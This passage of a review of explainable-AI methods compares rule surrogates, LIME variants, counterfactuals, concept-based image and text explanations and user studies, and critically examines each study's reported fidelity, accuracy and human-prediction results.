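| Counterfactual | One input | What would change the output? | Outputs | One search per case | Several answers may be equally close | Impossible or impractical changes |

### Surrogate rules against Anchors and DiCE

State and colleagues compared Anchors with rules from global surrogate trees on 100 cases of census income data. The table shows the results when they required a confidence of at least 95%. The tree of depth 3 had 92.1% fidelity, and the tree of depth 5 had 94.8%.

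| Method | Cases answered | Conditions per rule | Precision | Coverage | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 100% | 2.66 | 93.0% | 17.4% | 0.303 |
| Tree of depth 3 | 70% | 2.97 | 97.9% | 69.4% | 0.009 |
| Tree of depth 5 | 76% | 4.00 | 98.8% | 60.2% | 0.010 |

The tree's rules were broader and more precise than those from Anchors, but the averages leave out the cases the tree could not answer. If those cases are counted as zero coverage, the tree of depth 3 still has 49% coverage, well above Anchors. Precision is harder to correct, because the unanswered cases were probably the difficult ones. Anchors also fell short of the 95% precision the researchers had asked for. The reported times leave out the initial set-up.

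State and colleagues also compared the tree with DiCE, a tool that generates several different counterfactuals for each case. With five per case, DiCE's nearest counterfactual was 0.82 away on average, compared with 0.065 for the tree of depth 3, which produced an answer for 96% of cases. But the tree's figure is the distance to its own boundary, not the original model's. In the braking example, the staircase of crisp rules brakes at 19 m and 5 m/s and stops braking at 20 m, a change of 1 m, while the network keeps braking until 25 m. REASONX can check its counterfactuals against the original model, but State and colleagues do not report what share of them changed that model's output in the comparison with DiCE.

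*Fuzzy Rules for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions (FuzRED)* reports much larger differences in running time. The last column is Anchors' total time divided by the number of rules it produced before duplicates were removed.

| Task | FuzRED, total | Anchors, total | Anchors, per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 54 seconds | 16.1 hours | 38 seconds |
| Phishing | 105 seconds | 71.6 hours | 68 seconds |
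| Robot | 7 minutes | 129 minutes | 6 seconds |

FuzRED is far quicker than Anchors at describing a whole data set. The two take similar times to explain a single email, because FuzRED has to build its full rule set first. Anchors also seems to have used only one of the server's 48 processor cores. If the robot task could be split perfectly across all 48, Anchors would take about three minutes, less than FuzRED took.

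Even without duplicates, Anchors had 648 rules for spam, 548 for phishing and 155 for the robot, several times as many as FuzRED, partly because Anchors is designed to produce one rule for each case. The FuzRED team considers Anchors' thresholds harder to read than words such as "high", and calls a threshold of 3.71 arbitrary because the inputs are whole numbers. However, that threshold applies to the average length of runs of capital letters, which need not be a whole number. The team did not test either kind of rule on people.

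### Replacing LIME's linear model

A linear model fits poorly where the network's output curves sharply. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, replace it with a tree whose splits are gradual. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the variations around an input, then replace each test of whether x exceeds a threshold a with tanh(γ(x − a)), which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. They then adjust all the thresholds and outputs together to match the network more closely.

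The table compares three versions of LIME, tested on networks with four hidden layers trained on eight data sets. It gives each version's fidelity as R² for four of the data sets and the average over all eight.

| Data | Linear model | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames house prices | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
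| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Average of all eight | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The neural tree was the most faithful on every data set except Ames, where the linear model was best. The diabetes and Ames results show that rules do not always describe local behaviour better than a straight line does, because a tree with abrupt splits has to approximate a slope in steps.

The neural tree fit better than the linear model but was less stable. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured stability as the similarity between explanations from repeated runs. On the digits data, it was 0.98 for the linear model and 0.82 for the neural tree. They argue that more variation raises the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but a user who runs the method once sees only one explanation.

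They also argue that people can still read a neural tree by following one path. That is less clear, because they set γ to 1, which makes the splits very gradual. An input one unit above a threshold gives only tanh(1) = 0.76, so the output blends several paths, much as overlapping fuzzy rules jointly determine an output.

HF-LIME, introduced in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025), changes both LIME's surrogate model and its sampling. It builds a curve from straight pieces, using terms such as max(0, x − t), which is zero until x passes a threshold t. It draws samples directly from a ball around the input, whereas LIME draws them widely and gives distant ones less weight. Across five data sets and three kinds of classifier, its typical error was 64.8% lower than LIME's.

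Most of that improvement seems to come from the sampling. LEMON, an earlier method, uses the same sampling with a linear model, and its error was 47% lower than LIME's. HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's. Shrestha and colleagues tested all three methods on samples from inside the ball, which favours LEMON and HF-LIME because they were also trained there. LEMON did better than HF-LIME in a few settings, although the paper describes HF-LIME as the best in all of them. For example, on a breast-cancer network at LIME's default width, LEMON's error was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287.

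The width of the neighbourhood mattered more than the type of model. For a network that classifies wines, HF-LIME's error rose from 0.008 in the narrowest neighbourhood to 0.202 at LIME's default width. LIME's error in the narrowest neighbourhood was 0.064, lower than HF-LIME's at the default width. However, a linear explanation that is accurate in a tiny region may be of very little help in understanding how the network behaves outside it.

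### What people learn from each kind of explanation

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared rules with examples in two experiments. Participants without diabetes imagined that they had it and received advice from a system on whether to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw contrasting rules, such as a temperature below which the system advises a lower dose and another above which it advises a normal one. Another group saw two similar past situations with different advice, and a third group saw no explanation.

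In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations and then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones. Those who had seen rules were better at naming the factor that decided the advice, but not significantly better at predicting the advice. They also rated their own understanding of the system higher than people without explanations did. But across all participants, these ratings had almost no correlation with how well people predicted the advice (r = −0.007). The prediction result needs some caution because the paper prints the same test statistic for both tasks, and that value would indicate a clear effect.

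In the second experiment, another 45 people used a system that was right two-thirds of the time. They practised with feedback and then made 30 decisions. Both rules and examples made people follow the system's advice more often than no explanation did, including when the advice was wrong, but neither led to significantly more correct decisions. The rule explanations were completely faithful to the system, whose advice came from a short list of fixed rules, but this did not stop people from trusting bad advice.

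In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested more types of explanation by asking 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications. Some had no AI help, some saw only the AI's prediction, and the rest also saw examples, feature scores, rules or counterfactuals. None of the explanations met the researchers' threshold for improving accuracy in the main test. The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect, as high confidence more than tripled the odds that people followed its prediction.

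Counterfactuals looked more promising in a follow-up analysis that separated the AI's correct predictions from its mistakes. They seem to have helped people mainly when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. However, participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature scores. Twelve people called rules useful and easy to understand, while twelve others found them hard to understand, pointing out that the rules came without reasons.

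More faithful feature scores do not always help people either. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw heatmaps showing which part of a time series had influenced a model. The researchers moved the highlighted region so that it only partly overlapped the true one. With 70% or 55% overlap, participants predicted the model's decisions with close to chance accuracy. But greater overlap did not always produce better predictions, and some people who predicted well still described the model's rule incorrectly.

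Simulatability is the degree to which explanations help someone predict a model's outputs. Some researchers now measure it more cheaply by using language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can predict the outputs without using the explanations, so their accuracy does not prove that the explanations were useful.

### Comparisons that remain unfair

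No single score covers all these methods, because they produce different kinds of output. SHAP values add up to the network's output for one input by design, but they do not predict its output for any other input, so they have no fidelity score in the sense used for rules. Rules have precision and coverage. Counterfactuals can be measured by their distance from the original input and by whether they change the network's output. Converting one kind of output into another requires extra assumptions. For instance, the SHAP values of 4 and 1 do not determine what the braking network would do at a gap of 30 m unless we also know that its score is linear.

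User studies come closest to a common measure because participants can attempt the same task whichever explanation they see, but the choice of task can favour one method. Asking participants for the decisive factor suits rules that name it, as in van der Waa and colleagues' first experiment. Asking what an applicant should change to get a loan suits counterfactuals, and asking about unfamiliar cases suits a global rule set. Neither van der Waa and colleagues nor Cau and Spano tested a global rule set fitted to a neural network, so their results do not show whether people would learn more from such a rule set than from LIME or SHAP.

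## Do the methods work on images, text and large models?

The conditions in the earlier rules, such as "the gap is short", make sense because each input means something by itself. Single pixels have no such meaning, and single tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model processes as units) often have none either. Rules over pixels can match an image network closely, but readable rules need conditions about something larger, such as a whole picture, part of an object or the topic of a text. Someone then has to find out what those conditions respond to.

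### Rules over pixels

The method in *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) puts a fixed layer in front of an image network to round each pixel's brightness to a limited number of levels. The network's answer can then change only at known brightness values, which supply the thresholds for the rules. To build a rule, the algorithm starts from one training image and keeps adding the condition that raises fidelity most, until the rule matches the network on every training image it covers or reaches a step limit. It builds a rule for each training image, then selects rules in order of coverage, widest first, until every image is covered.

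The rules had more than 99% fidelity to a network that finds cracks in buildings from images of 64 × 64 pixels. There were about 1,100 rules, averaging 14 conditions each, for a total of nearly 16,000 conditions. Fidelity was above 96% on handwritten digits and 93% on telling happy faces from others. These figures may be slightly generous, because when an image satisfies rules for several classes, the method discards the rules that disagree with the network.

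Drawing the conditions as dots on the image makes some rules easier to follow. Two of the crack rules require a dark spot near the middle and brightness elsewhere. In some rules for happy faces, the dots fall on the teeth and the corners of the mouth, but only when the face is in the usual position. Because the condition applies to a fixed pixel rather than to teeth, the dot for the teeth landed on the lower lip in one photograph of a turned head.

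### Rules that point to pictures

Angelov and Soares (2020), in *Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)*, used whole pictures as conditions. Their classifier, xDNN, selects prototypes by density, much as the highway rules do. It first passes each image through VGG-16, a network that has already learned from other photographs, and takes 4,096 numbers from one of its later layers. It then compares images by the distance between these numbers. A finished rule has the form

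IF the image looks like picture 1 OR it looks like picture 2 OR … THEN daylight scene.

| Task | Classes | xDNN accuracy | Deep network's accuracy | Size of the rule set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road scenes | 7 | 99.59% | 99.51% | 27 MegaClouds |
| Caltech-256 objects | 257 | 75.41% | 73.2% | 721 MegaClouds |
| Caltech-101 objects | 102 | 94.31% | 90.32% | – |
| COVID-19 lung scans | 2 | 88.6% | 84.7% | 63 prototypes |

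The deep network in the first three rows is VGG-16. On road scenes, xDNN's lead is about four images out of 4,656. The images were recorded from moving vehicles, so near-identical frames may have helped both classifiers.

None of these figures measures fidelity. xDNN learns from the true labels and replaces the last layers of VGG-16, so it is a new classifier rather than a surrogate for the old one. Its explanations also go no further than the 4,096 features, which have no names. A doctor who sees that a new lung scan "looks like" a stored one cannot tell whether the match comes from damaged tissue or from the scanner's contrast settings.

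The picture may not show the features the rule uses. As with the highway prototypes, a prototype's features change whenever another sample joins it, but the stored picture stays the same. The road-scene model is also larger than the count of 27 MegaClouds suggests, because xDNN classifies new images by comparing them with the individual prototypes.

### A scorecard for each class

Instead of whole pictures, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, use parts of pictures. Their teacher is a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. AtomEx explains one class at a time:

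1. Run the network on 16 slightly shifted copies of the image to get a description of each point on a 56 × 56 grid.
2. Assign each point to the most similar of 20 learned prototypes. Ten of these define groups that the explanation may use, and the other ten absorb irrelevant regions.
3. Give a group its points if it covers a large enough share of the image.
4. Accept the class if the total reaches a required score.

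To learn the prototypes, the researchers train a small network to reproduce the teacher's yes-or-no decisions from the map of groups alone. They then freeze the groups and fit the scorecard. The next table applies the beagle scorecard, which requires six points, to two photographs.

| Group | Share needed | Points | Beagle | Black dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the head | 0.64% | 5 | 5.23% | 0.03% |
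| Paws and legs | 0.86% | 2 | 1.34% | 0.13% |
| Muzzle and face | 4.82% | 2 | 4.21% | 0.19% |
| Ears | 0.67% | 2 | 4.66% | 10.84% |
| Neck and back | 1.28% | 2 | 4.62% | 1.28% |
| Total points | | | 11 | 4 |

Across 20 randomly chosen classes, with three cards for each, balanced fidelity averaged 98.4%. Balanced fidelity is the average of agreement on images that the network puts in the class and agreement on images that it does not. Of the 60 cards, 58 used four to six groups.

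The score is less impressive for a rare class. Suppose the network calls one image in a thousand a school bus, and the card is wrong on 1.6% of those images and 1.6% of the rest. Out of 100,000 images, the card would accept about 98 of the 100 that the network calls school buses, along with about 1,600 others.

The cards do worst on similar classes. Of the images from the five most similar classes that the network rejected, the cards rejected only 62%, and the beagle cards rejected just 16%. Letting groups subtract points raised the beagle figure to 31%. When the researchers replaced part of an image and the network's answer changed, the cards' answer rarely did. The rules therefore describe the network well only on ordinary photographs of classes that are easy to tell apart.

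Tredowicz and colleagues tested whether people can use the cards. Thirty participants studied three cards, each with six solved examples, and predicted the network's answers for 24 new photographs. They were right 60.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. On photographs where the card and the network disagreed, they were right only 30% of the time, because they followed the card.

### Who names the features?

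The researchers chose names such as "ears" themselves, after looking at pieces of images from each group. They then checked the groups against human annotations of object parts. Three of the five beagle groups had 85% to 92% of their pixels in the dog's head. But the overall match scored only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is well above chance but far below what one group per part would give. The "top of the head" group covers almost none of the black dog's image, although the dog's head is visible. One school-bus group consists of the road under the bus.

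In *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) automated the naming of neurons. They replaced the last layer of a vision transformer with 128 neurons and trained them to be fully on or off, with only a few on at once. A rule learner then produced an ordered list of rules over these neurons. To name a neuron, their program finds the ten images that activate it most, locates the regions it responds to and picks the label that overlaps most with those regions in hand-annotated images.

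For three kinds of room, the list was:

- IF there is a bed THEN bedroom
- OTHERWISE, IF there is no water cooler, tray, refrigerator or range THEN bathroom
- OTHERWISE, IF there is a refrigerator THEN kitchen

These rules were 99% accurate, but Padalkar and Gupta found that only the "bed" neuron responded clearly to what its name suggests. The other two reacted to a mixture of things.

The rule counts are less impressive than they look. Classifying ten kinds of room took ten rules, and classifying 43 kinds of traffic sign took 43, with little more than one condition per rule. Training encouraged each neuron to respond mainly to one class, so a typical rule amounts to "IF the bedroom neuron is on THEN bedroom". Such a rule leaves out the hard part of the decision, which is how the network gets from the image to that neuron's activation.

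The rules also do not explain the original transformer. On the ten rooms, the rules were 94% accurate and the original transformer was 76% accurate, so the two must disagree on at least 18% of images. Padalkar and Gupta do not report fidelity.

A stronger check is to change the image and see whether the feature switches off. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the features that feed an image network's final layer. For each image, it adds up the largest contributions to the predicted class until they reproduce the prediction. This took a median of three features for a vision transformer and one for ResNet-50, an older type of image network. It then blurs regions of the image, starting with those most likely to be responsible for the feature, until the feature falls below a threshold.

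The blurring shows that a region supports the feature in that image, but people still have to compare many images to decide what the regions have in common. Geng and colleagues set the threshold at the weakest activation among the images used to define the feature, so a slight blur can switch off a feature that was only just active.

In the VisionLogic study, 465 people saw images with explanations and then predicted the network's output on new images. They did better with VisionLogic than with two earlier concept methods on all three tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on two of them. VisionLogic starts from the network's own prediction instead of classifying images independently, so it has no fidelity score comparable to AtomEx's.

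### Rules for text classifiers

Using features that already have names avoids the naming problem. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) fitted a random forest to measured features of texts to approximate DeBERTa, a language model used to score writing. The forest reproduced 81% to 95% of the variation in DeBERTa's scores. Summaries based on theories of writing were easier to interpret but less faithful. The random forest is not a readable rule set, so it is still hard to see how the features combine to produce a score.

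*J-Miner* (2026) extracts compact rules over concepts from language models fine-tuned as classifiers. A program estimates which concepts a text contains, and a fixed rule turns those estimates into a verdict. Mistakes about concepts change the verdict only if their combined effect exceeds the rule's margin. In one version of J-Miner, such mistakes could not have changed the verdict for 83.9% of test texts. In another, the figure was 86.5%, even though that version identified the concepts less accurately. A verdict can therefore be right even when the concepts presented as the reasons for it are wrong.

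*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) uses rules to explain language models that judge whether text is harmful. The rules have the form "IF u DESPITE v", such as "harmful IF it explains how to make a weapon DESPITE a fictional setting". The paper explains two judges, Granite Guardian (5 billion parameters) and Llama Guard (8 billion). For one of them, fidelity ranged from 71% to 98% over five data sets. The 98% came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where always predicting "harmful" might do nearly as well.

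Llama Guard appears to be the largest network for which researchers have measured the fidelity of a rule set. Its task, deciding whether a text is harmful, is much narrower than writing open-ended answers.

### Reading neurons and features directly

Some researchers interpret a network's internal units one by one instead of building a surrogate. They usually do this by looking at the inputs that activate each unit most. If every neuron had one stable meaning, a rule extractor could name each neuron once and use it as a condition in its rules. The rules would then show how the neurons combine to produce an answer, which a list of neurons does not.

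Some neurons are hard to describe with a single name. In one image network, Geng and colleagues found a single feature that helped explain predictions in 534 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A name that fits this feature in pictures of dogs may not fit it in pictures of furniture.

The examples that activate a unit most strongly also don't show what switches it off. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses rules to describe features inside GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The features come from sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a layer's activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. One rule promotes "English" when a Canadian city is followed by "speaks". An absence rule suppresses "English" when the city is Montreal, which a reader couldn't learn from only the texts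 that activate the feature.

About 100 of the simpler, promoting rules described most features well, though features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted them less closely. Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. At 100 rules per feature, that sample alone would need more than a million rules. The test was also fairly easy because it compared each feature's strongest activations with cases where the feature was completely inactive.

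In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite an entire small transformer as a program in RASP, a language designed to describe transformer computations. They then intervene on parts of the program to find a small piece that is sufficient by itself. This often produced simple programs for transformers that could handle longer inputs than those in their training data. The tasks involved algorithms and artificial languages, so the results do not show that a large language model contains equally simple programs.

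### Four tests for a simple rule

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, from May 2026, sets a stricter standard than fidelity alone. A tabular foundation model is a transformer that receives a table of labelled rows and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. The study accepts a simple rule as a faithful surrogate only if it passes four tests:

- The rule's probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
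- Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
- Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is at least 0.8. If chance alone would give 50% agreement, this requires 90%.
- The rule still works after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network it names.

For TabPFNv2, the rule is a vote in which each labelled row votes for its own label, weighted by the attention the model gives that row at layer 9. This rule passed all four tests on 40 of 49 data sets. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the model's internal representations of the rows in each class and picks the class with the nearest average. This rule passed all four on 43. A vote was also the best rule for a third model, Mitra, but it failed because its accuracy was 4.5 points too low on average.

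TabPFNv2's vote was 5.0 points less accurate than the model on average, so it would also fail the second test if judged the same way as Mitra. For 40 data sets to pass, the gap on the other nine must average about 14 points. A gap that large is possible because the vote matched the model less well on data with many classes.

The interventions provide better evidence than the scores. When the researchers made TabPFNv2 attend equally to every row at layer 9, its accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always choosing the most common class. This shows that the attention weights are necessary, though later layers may also contribute. Applying TabICLv2's rule to TabPFNv2 lowered accuracy by 33 points, and applying TabPFNv2's rule to TabICLv2 lowered it by about 40, even though the two models are almost equally accurate. The rules also predicted weaknesses; changing the labels of the most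 heavily weighted rows, for example, damages TabPFNv2's predictions.

### One language model as a stand-in for another

Researchers often study an open language model hoping to understand a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The surrogate is another opaque network rather than a set of rules, but the question is still whether a surrogate that gives the same answers as the original model does so for the same reasons.

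For yes-or-no questions about a passage, the researchers compared how strongly the two models in each pair favoured "yes". They then removed one sentence at a time and compared how much each model's preference shifted. This shift is the sentence's attribution. The table shows the median squared correlation between models, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Questions | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
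| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Yes, and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| No, and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Across all questions, the models agree much more on predictions than on attributions. Much of this gap arises because both models tend towards "yes" on one group of questions and "no" on the other. Within each group the gap almost disappears, and it reverses when both models are right. Models can therefore agree on predictions without agreeing on attributions, but the results do not show that they always agree less on attributions.

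Similar internal activity was an even poorer predictor of attributions. The open models' attention patterns had a median squared correlation of 0.90 with each other, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions.

A stand-in model works better on some questions than on others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where Qwen's own answer depended heavily on one sentence, it picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the other questions, it was right 47% of the time.
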